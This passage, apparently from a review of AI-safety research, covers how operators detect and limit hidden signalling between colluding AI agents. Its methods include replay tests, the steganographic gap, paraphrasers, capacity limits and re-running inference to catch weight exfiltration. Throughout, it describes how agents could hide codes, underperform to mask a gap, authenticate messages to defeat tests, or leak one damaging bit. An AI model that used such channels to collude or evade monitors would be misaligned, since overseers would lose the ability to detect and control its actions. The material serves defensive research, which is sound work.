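A signal helps colluding agents only if it changes what the receiver does. The prisoners' word count, for example, matters only if it affects when or how they try to escape. An operator can therefore look for evidence of a hidden signal in the receiver's behaviour, even if the message looks ordinary. If the receiver is a computer program, the operator can also rerun it with an altered message and compare the results.

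### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signalling", where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from "positive listening", where another agent's messages change its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play simple games with a message channel, and found that the messages predicted the sender's next move but had no effect on the other player. A monitor that found information in these messages could have wrongly concluded that the agents were coordinating.

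Comparing messages with later actions can also miss real communication. Lowe and colleagues describe a game in which one player truthfully announces its move and the other chooses the best reply. The payoffs change at random every round, so the best reply to a given announcement changes too. Averaged over many rounds, the second player's moves look unrelated to the announcements, even though that player uses every one of them. A better test changes the message and keeps everything else the same. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies this method to agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text.

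Honest messages also affect what agents do, so a change in behaviour is not suspicious in itself. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, studied teams of four agents in which a coordinator advised an executor, the agent that took the final action. Zhu recorded the advice once, then gave the executor the real message, a neutral message in the same format or no message. When a required approval or other condition was missing, the executor broke the rules 21.4% of the time with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none. On other tasks, where the executor needed information from its team to act safely, the real message raised the rate of safe completion by 74 percentage points. Neither effect required a secret convention, so to isolate a hidden signal, an operator also needs to know how a similar agent without such a convention would respond to the same message.

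### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, make this comparison on a task that the operator can score. They measure how useful a message is to a model by how much it improves the model's results:

usefulness = best average score with the message − best average score without it

The steganographic gap compares the receiver with an outsider, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the convention:

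gap = usefulness to the receiver − usefulness to the outsider

Dividing the gap by the usefulness to the receiver gives a normalised version:

normalised gap = 1 − (usefulness to the outsider / usefulness to the receiver)

Suppose a message raises the receiver's share of correct trading decisions from 50% to 90%, and the outsider's from 50% to 60%. The gap is 40 − 10, or 30 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A normalised gap of 0 means the message helps both models equally, and a gap of 1 means it helps only the receiver.

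The operator can measure the gap without knowing the cover distribution, so the method can work even if coded messages have exactly the same probabilities as honest ones. The size of the gap depends on how much the hidden information helps with the task, whatever its length, so a long hidden message with no bearing on the task would produce no gap. This is an advantage against short one-off signals, because one hidden bit that means "sell" could produce a large gap.

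Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on small models that tracked a coin through up to eight flips. The models were told only whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then used it to name the final side, so it was both sender and receiver. One model wrote in plain language, another used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. They then gave each model's reasoning to the others.

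| Receiver's code | Outsider's code | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, East, Moon, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |
| Sun, East, Moon, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |

In the last row, the reasoning improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the outsider's by 37, which gives 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. The outsiders in the last two rows both lacked two code words, but the one in the last row recovered far more of the information. It could probably work out what the missing words meant from the ones it knew. For example, if "West" followed "Moon" after a flip that landed on the same side, both words had to mean tails.

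Outsiders also did better when they reasoned for longer. Anwar and colleagues made two models reason more about the Sun-and-Moon text by adding the word "Wait" to their reasoning. As the models wrote more, the gap shrank and they more often stated what the code words meant. They could check their guesses against the rules of the coin puzzle. An outsider that reads one remark about rain has nothing similar to check against, so longer reasoning would probably help it much less.

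A paraphraser can also be trained to reduce the gap. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for making the coin reasoning as useful to the outsider as to the receiver, and penalised it if the receiver's answers got worse. The paraphraser learned to translate the code words back into "heads" and "tails", which reduced the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06. The outsider's gain in accuracy rose from about 4 points to 48, while the receiver's stayed at 51. A paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap left it at 0.91. The paraphraser trained with that reward made the hidden information readable instead of destroying it, but it learned from many examples of one code, which it would not have for a code that agents use only once.

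### Choosing the outsider and the task

A positive gap may only mean that the outsider is a poor match for the receiver. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and asked various outsiders to find a secret in its reasoning. For the most heavily trained version, the normalised gap was 0.20 with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the outsider and 1.00 with GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, so the larger gap is weak evidence that it was worse at breaking the cipher. Anwar and colleagues suggest that its safety training may discourage it from working with disguised text. They recommend comparing outsiders of different abilities, since a gap that persists with capable outsiders is better evidence of a code.

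Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the method. The operator must be able to intercept the message and replay it to both models. It must also be able to test their responses safely, for example in a simulated market with no real sales. Finally, the hidden information must affect those responses within the period the test covers. A model's written reasoning usually meets all three conditions. A message that leads to a sale weeks later would fail the last one.

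The operator also needs a task with known correct answers, which makes the gap hard to interpret for a single message. Suppose an odd phrase makes the receiver sell in every replay, and selling is correct. If the phrase had no hidden meaning and pushed the receiver towards a random choice, that choice would still be correct half the time. More replays wouldn't help, because the receiver would give the same answer to the same question. Anwar and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over many questions, including 400 coin puzzles. For a single message, it is easier to test whether the receiver changes its decision, without judging whether the decision was right.

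### The partner–outsider test

Denamganaï tests whether a message's exact wording matters more to its intended receiver, the partner, than to an outsider. The operator takes the partner's logged prompt, which contains everything the partner read before acting, and reruns it several times unchanged and several times with the sender's last message paraphrased. The operator then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes. Because the operator replays only prompts, it doesn't have to reconstruct the market or the other agents.

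Let p(a) be the probability that an agent takes action a after the original message, and q(a) the probability after the rewording. The agent's sensitivity to wording is the total variation distance between the two, averaged over the messages tested:

sensitivity = average of ½ × [sum over actions of |p(a) − q(a)|]

The test score is then

score = partner's sensitivity − outsider's sensitivity

An agent that always holds its price after the original message and always lowers it after the rewording has a sensitivity of 1. Two small samples of replies will usually differ a little even if the wording has no effect. To correct for this, Denamganaï collects a second set of replies to the original message and subtracts the distance between the two sets of replies to that message.

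The experiment used simulated ten-hour markets with three sellers and three buyers. Sellers could send one another a message every hour. In the markets with a code, two sellers were privately told that their bonus depended on their combined profit. When one of them sent a message, a first letter of S meant the other should hold its price, and L meant it should lower its price. A script wrote the sender's messages and varied the first letter without changing their ordinary meaning.

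Denamganaï also gave the messages to a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 5.5. The judge read only the scripted seller's messages in one version and every seller's messages in the other. The table shows the results for ten markets of each kind.

| Market | Test score (95% interval) | Flagged from one seller's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 | 9 |
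| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 | 10 |
| Joint bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 | 10 |
| Joint bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 | 6 |
| Joint bonus, code and stated intention | 0.48 if they agreed, 0.53 if not | 0 | 9 |

The partner–outsider test separated the markets with a code from those without one, but the judge did not. When the judge read only one seller's messages, it answered "no" in all 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten honest markets, and it flagged the fewest markets in the group that had only a code. It never identified the colluding pair. Its false alarms partly reflect how Denamganaï defined an honest market, because the other sellers had talked openly about minimum prices, which some people would call collusion.

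The joint bonus with neutral messages shows a limit of both methods. Sellers with the same incentives can keep prices high without telling each other anything, and a test of how they respond to messages cannot detect this.

The outsider could also have scored zero by ignoring every message. Denamganaï checked this in the markets where the sender stated its intention openly, and found that the outsider did respond. The effect was only 0.05 and 0.14 on two measures that run from 0 to 1, so the evidence that the outsider responded to the messages is weaker than the evidence that the partner used the code.

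The test also needs a paraphraser that removes the code but keeps the meaning, which was easy for the first-letter code. Anwar and colleagues tried harder cases with summaries of loan applications. A code based on upper-case or lower-case headings completely survived a paraphraser instructed to keep the text's structure. A more aggressive paraphraser removed most of that code, but a judge found that it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries across six codes. In one case, it turned annual expenses into monthly ones. In a partner–outsider test, a code that survives paraphrasing would go unnoticed, and a change in meaning could make honest agents act differently.

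### Replaying a single message

Replay can create the repetition that a one-off signal lacks. Each time the operator reruns the partner's logged prompt, the partner applies the same convention to the same message. The operator can therefore use the partner as a decoder without knowing the convention, provided that the partner's instructions or notes contain it. The earlier limit on unknown conventions does not rule this out, because replay gives the monitor the partner's responses as well as the message.

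Denamganaï did not test whether this works for a single message. Each estimate in the experiment combines 40 messages, with five replies from each agent to the rewording and ten to the original. With five replies to each version, the clearest possible result for one message would be five holds after the original and none after the rewording. If the wording made no difference and five of the ten replies were holds, all five would follow the same version by chance once in 126 times.

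More replays can provide stronger evidence. Suppose an operator runs each version ten times, and the partner holds its price in nine replays of the original and one replay of the rewording. That makes ten holds in 20 replies. If the wording had no effect, all 184,756 ways to distribute ten holds among 20 replies would be equally likely. In 100 of them, exactly nine holds follow the original, and in one of them all ten do. Including equally uneven results in the other direction, the probability is

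2 × (100 + 1) / 184,756 ≈ 0.0011

Such a result would occur by chance about one time in 1,000. If the outsider held its price equally often after both versions, the operator would have good evidence from a single message that the message's wording meant something only to the partner.

This evidence is much weaker if the operator tests every message. In a log of a million honest messages, chance could produce up to about 1,100 results like this one. If the log also contained ten signals, as in the earlier base-rate example, nearly all the alarms would be false. But the operator can replay the flagged messages again, whereas a monitor that only reads them cannot get more evidence. If the partner held its price in 18 of 20 replays of the original and two of 20 of the rewording, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance would be about one in two million, and the operator could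 expect less than one such false alarm in the whole log.

The first round of tests requires the most replies. Replaying two versions of each message ten times with two agents takes 40 replies per message, or 40 million for the log. The operator could halve this number by running the outsider only when the partner's behaviour changes, and could reduce it far more by testing only messages that came just before a suspicious action. With 1,000 suspicious sales and one message to test for each, even the first round would produce about one false alarm by chance.

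Running more replays does not remove differences that have an innocent cause. For example, two warehouse agents might agree that "urgent" means today and "pressing" means this week. A paraphraser that swaps these words would change the partner's behavior but not the outsider's. If 0.1% of honest messages contained such shorthand, the test would wrongly flag about 1,000 messages in a log of a million. Denamganaï leaves harmless shorthand to future work, so its effect on the false-alarm rate is unknown.

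The test can also miss a real signal. If the code means "hold your price" and the partner would have held it anyway, removing the code doesn't change what the partner does. A rewording may also preserve the code by accident. With the prisoners' word-counting code, about half of all rewordings of a message with an odd number of words would also have an odd number. Using several rewordings reduces this risk, since five independent ones would all preserve the code only about one time in 32.

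Finally, the replay has to reproduce what the partner originally did. The most common reply to the unaltered prompt matched the logged action in 84% of the turns checked in one set of Denamganaï's markets and 92% in another. An operator that wants to use the test later needs to keep the full prompts and the exact model version.

### Codes based on meaning

Even an ideal paraphraser preserves codes that depend on a message's meaning rather than its wording. If agents use a remark about rain to mean "sell", the paraphrase still mentions rain, so the partner–outsider score is zero.

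The steganographic gap can detect some meaning codes. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write loan summaries that described applicants' education and jobs favourably if they were English and unfavourably if they were Welsh. In this artificial dataset, nationality determined whether an application should be accepted. The receiver, a model that had learned the code, made every decision correctly, while an outsider trained on ordinary summaries got 72% right. This gap of 28 points barely changed when either paraphraser rewrote the summaries. However, the receiver had learned the code from about 2,000 examples, and Anwar and colleagues knew the correct decision for each application. An operator would have neither advantage with a meaning code that agents use once.

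An operator could also delete the remark about rain and replay the prompt. It would be suspicious if the partner stopped selling but the outsider behaved as before. However, the partner might have an honest reason to care about rain, such as a private instruction about a shipment that bad weather would delay. Rewording the remark avoids this problem because it keeps the information an honest partner needs.

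### Missing context and delayed effects

A replay can also fail if it leaves out something the receiver needs to use the signal. Suppose the receiver combines a hidden bit with the day's oil price. A 1 means "sell" if the price has risen and "wait" if it has fallen, while a 0 means the reverse. Without the price, the bit does not help even a receiver that knows the convention, so the steganographic gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues prove that this can happen and recommend making the test conditions as close as possible to real ones. They also prove that for any finite list of test tasks, some hidden message affects none of them. A longer list still helps, because a hidden message must be irrelevant to more tasks to go undetected.

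Delayed effects are harder to test. If a remark about rain means "sell next month", it may not change the receiver's next action. The partner–outsider test also alters only the latest message, so it would miss a code carried by earlier ones. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that detecting a signal by its effects helps only if the effects appear in time to prevent harm. A test on logged prompts can identify the message that led to a sale, but the operator would have to run the test before the order takes effect to stop the sale.

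### Shared models and agents that expect a test

The outsider in Denamganaï's test has the same weights as the partner. If the convention comes from those weights, the outsider may follow it too, which would lower the score. An outsider from another developer would be less likely to share the convention, but it might also respond differently for unrelated reasons. Denamganaï proposes comparing several outsiders but has not yet tested this. The convention probably came from the pair's shared history if the score disappears when an outsider receives a summary of their past exchanges, and from the shared weights if the score rises with an outsider based on a different model.

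Denamganaï also assumes that the colluding agents do not expect the test. A receiver that expected it might deliberately perform badly to reduce the steganographic gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because a receiver that ignored all messages would attract attention. To hide the gap, it would have to perform about as well as the outsider, and the operator can keep the outsider's identity secret or use several outsiders. An exact replay of the original prompt also gives the receiver no new clue that it is being tested, but the receiver may notice the change in the reworded version.

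Agents could also authenticate their messages by including evidence that each one came from the partner. Schroeder de Witt warns that an overseer could then no longer pose as one of the agents to check for a hidden channel. Denamganaï expects authentication to defeat the partner–outsider test as well. It might not always do so, because a partner that obeyed the original message but ignored an unauthenticated rewording would still change its behaviour. The experiments do not settle this because none of their agents tried to avoid detection.

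## Limiting the channel and the harm instead of detecting the signal

An operator can also reduce the opportunities for covert signals without trying to recognise them. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. The program could leak the data through the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy and the program could encode the data in the exact amount.

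If the bill can be any whole number of cents from $100.00 to $110.23, it has 1,024 possible amounts and can carry 10 bits. Permitting only four prices would reduce that to 2 bits. Lampson estimated that suitable restrictions on the form of bills would leave a few bits or tens of bits, and that getting to zero would take more far-reaching measures.

Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program sends through the channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can refuse the job. The refusal needs care because a program that has already read the data could leak one bit by accepting or refusing.

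Bills and the messages that agents send one another are meant to carry information. Programs can also leak data through effects not intended for communication, such as how heavily they load the computer. With a suitable code, any nonzero effect can carry information. The system can mask the effect by slowing the program down or adding needless disk activity, but this may be inefficient. For a customer who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests limiting the channel's capacity as a more efficient alternative.

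### Fixed forms and fixed times

If the receiver can observe any of N possibilities, a channel carries at most log₂ N bits per observation. Suppose a warehouse agent fills in a daily form with three fields, each with four options. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to fill it in, so its content can carry at most 6 bits. If the agent also chooses the hour at which it sends the form, the timing can carry additional bits.

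| Daily form | Possibilities | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Three fields of four options, any hour | 1,536 | 10.6 bits |
| Three fields of four options, always at noon | 64 | 6 bits |
| No free field, any hour | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| No free field, always at noon | 1 | 0 bits |

A separate program has to send the form at noon every day, even if the agent has done nothing, so that the agent can't signal by choosing when or whether to send it.

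This limit holds for every sender, even an agent that exceeds the entropy limit on hidden messages because it doesn't mind looking odd, since there are only 64 ways to fill in the form. The operator can lower the limit further by checking the answers. If stock records determine the correct answers to two of the fields and a trusted program corrects any wrong ones, the agent can freely choose only the third. The form then carries at most 2 bits, which is still more than a one-off signal needs.

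The main drawback is that the agent can no longer report anything unexpected, such as a swan blocking the loading bay. A free-text box for other news would restore most of the channel. Fixed timing also delays urgent messages. If the form goes out at noon, a fault at 1 p.m. goes unreported for 23 hours. Hourly forms would cut the delay to at most an hour, but 24 forms a day can carry up to 144 bits.

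Limiting what an agent can send usually reduces its usefulness along with the channel's capacity, because an agent that can tell its receiver something new also has a choice about what to send. An exception is work whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, if the task is to find the prime factors of a large number and list them in ascending order, there is only one correct answer, so the agent does useful work but can choose only whether to give that answer.

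### Cryptographic protocols without hidden channels

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) applied a similar idea to games such as poker, played over a network without a trusted dealer. Two players who secretly tell each other about their cards have a large advantage. A secure protocol for such a game needs random numbers, in which players can hide signals that nobody can detect. Lepinski and colleagues therefore tried to prevent the signals rather than detect them.

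Their protocol has two phases. In the first, the players generate all the random numbers they will need, before anyone has cards. Dishonest players can exchange hidden messages at this stage, but they have no cards to discuss. The second phase involves no new randomness. Once a player has decided on a move, only one message can express it, and the player must prove that the message follows from the move and the earlier random numbers. The proof also has only one acceptable form. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

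The protocol also requires the players to exchange sealed physical envelopes at the end of the first phase. The envelopes contain random numbers that go into each player's secret key, so that no accomplice can know the key in advance. Lepinski and colleagues prove that some private physical channel is necessary.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the protocol lets dishonest players communicate no more than they could if each sat in a sealed room with a line to an honest dealer. They can still agree on a strategy beforehand and signal through their bets. Because a player is free to bet $20 instead of $25, two players who have agreed on what that choice means can use it as a one-off signal. Any player can also abort the game, and the proof does not cover physical signals such as coughs or the timing of messages.

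*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) describes a defense that adds randomness instead of removing it. A reverse firewall is a machine between a user's computer and the outside world that alters the computer's messages, in case someone has tampered with the computer. Suppose a protocol calls for a random digit, and a corrupted computer picks 7 to leak a secret. If the firewall adds its own random digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, every result from 0 to 9 is equally likely, whatever the computer picked. In a real protocol, the firewall must do this without breaking the rest of the exchange.

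Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show how to convert any protocol into one with a firewall that stops a tampered computer from leaking information to an eavesdropper. The firewall works without the user's secrets. If users place several firewalls in a row, only one has to be correct. *Guarding the Signal* (2025) applies the approach to secure messaging.

A reverse firewall has an easier task than a paraphraser, because a random digit has no meaning to preserve. But it removes only signals hidden in the protocol's random choices, so the intended recipient of an encrypted message still gets whatever text the sender wrote.

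### Re-running the model

A language model's output also depends on random numbers, which a program called a sampler uses to pick each token. A starting value called a seed determines all of these numbers, so in principle anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed can reproduce the text.

A monitor that has the sampler's seed and can reproduce the output exactly can catch some signals that no reader could detect. Certain encodings replace the sampler's random numbers with hidden bits and leave the probability of each text unchanged, so the result looks like something an honest agent might have written. The monitor can regenerate the one text an honest agent would have written with that seed and compare the two. A single mismatch reveals tampering, even if the sender never uses the convention again.

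*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check to stop a compromised server from hiding a model's weights in its answers. A trusted log records each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate server re-runs a random selection of these records. The second server can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically several times as fast as generating it.

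Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. These small differences cause honest mismatches. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched when both runs used the same seed. Where the tokens differed, there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives.

A sender can hide signals among these honest mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues bound the leak by counting the tokens the check would accept at each step. If it would accept A tokens, that step carries at most log₂ A bits. In their experiments, about 2% of steps had more than one acceptable token. If each of those steps had exactly two, a 500-token answer would have about ten of them and could carry roughly 10 bits. For one model, they estimate the check would extend the time needed to steal the weights from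 about one day to more than 200 days.

Ten bits is still more than enough for a message such as "sell". Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that re-running can limit the channel but not remove it, and that small secrets may still leak. On one model, their e-process never detected an attacker that leaked up to 0.03 bits per token, or about one bit every 33 tokens.

More recent work aims to eliminate the mismatches. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced models' calculations bit for bit on standard software. This required a record of the type of processor, the exact weights, the software versions, how the processors divided the work, and how many requests they handled together at each step. The method failed only for a few models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces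 the rounding of several Nvidia processors on an ordinary computer, so an auditor does not need identical hardware.

If outputs can be reproduced exactly, the check is pass or fail. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a way to get identical results on a fixed system regardless of what other requests it is handling, but its guarantee covers only models that always pick the most likely token. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that users increasingly ask for reproducible output and that popular serving systems have begun to support it.

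Random checks work best against a sender that cheats regularly. If 0.1% of records are false, Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 of them will find at least one false record with a probability of

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

If only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have a 0.32% chance of finding it. The operator would have to re-run every answer to catch a one-off signal reliably.

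The verifier also needs the model's weights. If the owner will not share them, a cryptographic proof can replace the re-run, but this is much slower. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that a single inference with a 70-billion-parameter model took about 13.9 hours including the proof, although checking the proof took only 46 seconds. Comparing internal activations alone is not enough because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a provider could write any text, run the model on it and report the matching activations.

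An exact re-run proves that the text is what the given weights produce from the given prompt, settings and seed. This rules out tampering with the sampler or editing the text afterwards. But someone other than the sender must choose the seed, because a sender who can choose the seed can choose between outputs.

Re-running an agent does not rule out a signalling convention held in its prompt or weights. If the agent's instructions say that a remark about rain means "sell", the re-run produces the same remark and the check passes. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their scheme offers no defence if revealing the weights is part of the model's intended behaviour.

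### When one bit is enough

These methods can shrink a hidden channel to a few bits, but Schroeder de Witt argues that this may not reduce the harm much. The argument starts with a customer who cannot calculate Lampson's bill and can only judge whether it is plausible. The customer can still limit the total leak to the number of bills times the capacity of each.

Suppose the program and its owner can both reason about what would be worth leaking. If one fact about the customer is obviously the most damaging, such as a likely loan default, both may settle on it as a focal point without communicating. The bill then only has to carry one bit, a yes or a no. A customer with a 10,000-bit record could keep 99.99% of it secret and still have the most damaging fact leaked.

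Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem. The limit on bits is still correct, but it does not limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record, so designers could often assume that a small leak would do little damage. That reasoning still works if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it does not select the most harmful information.
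- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The third condition can be very hard to meet. A diagnosis that applies to one customer in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so even a tenth of a bit per customer would be too much. The condition is much easier to meet when an attacker must leak many bits to do harm. A thief needs most of a model's weights to make a useful copy, and at 10 bits per answer, a one-terabyte model would take 800 billion answers to leak.

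Schroeder de Witt's paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. It cites evidence that language models tend to make the same choices in coordination games, though preliminary work suggests that this depends on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. This evidence is only indirect, because a one-bit leak also requires both agents to pick the same damaging fact. If eight facts seemed equally damaging, the sender would need another 3 bits to identify the one it meant, unless the agents had agreed on a fact in advance.

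The distinction between leakage and harm also predates the paper. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow already measure leaks by their value to an adversary. The paper adds an explanation of why capacity limits, a standard remedy for the confinement problem, may fail to protect against strategic agents.

Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to get worse as agents become more capable, because skills such as planning and software engineering also help them create and use hidden channels. Overseers become more capable too, but Schroeder de Witt argues that this mainly improves monitoring and capacity reduction, which may not limit harm. The paper has no measurements to support this prediction.

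### Limits on what agents can do together

An operator can instead limit what the agents are able to do, whatever they say to one another. Let A be the set of all combinations of actions that the system permits. Then

harm from the agents' actions ≤ largest harm from any combination in A

A signal can change which combination the agents pick, but it cannot add a new one to the set. The limit therefore holds whether the agents use wording codes, meaning codes, timing or focal points, and whether they use a convention once or a thousand times.

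Suppose 100 trading agents can each sell up to $10,000 of shares a day. If they acted independently, the chance of them all selling the maximum on the same day might be negligible. But a remark about rain, used as a covert signal, could prompt them all to do so, for a total of $1 million. A shared limit of $50,000 a day would cap their sales however well they coordinated, but it would also stop honest agents from selling $60,000 of shares in response to bad news.

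Schroeder de Witt finds the same principle in earlier work on multi-agent security, which recommends designing systems so that undetectable threats cannot cause unacceptable harm. To apply it, an operator has to decide how much harm is acceptable and identify every action that could contribute to that harm. If the operator limits share sales but forgets that the agents can also lend shares, the operator will underestimate the possible loss.

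Limits on actions do not help if the harm occurs outside the system. For example, a customer cannot control what the program's owner does once the owner learns that the customer is likely to default on a loan. In that case, the operator has to limit the information the sender receives. Lampson observed that a cautious customer would give a program only the data it needed. A program that never receives a customer's medical record cannot copy a diagnosis from it, but it may infer the diagnosis from other data, such as pharmacy payments.
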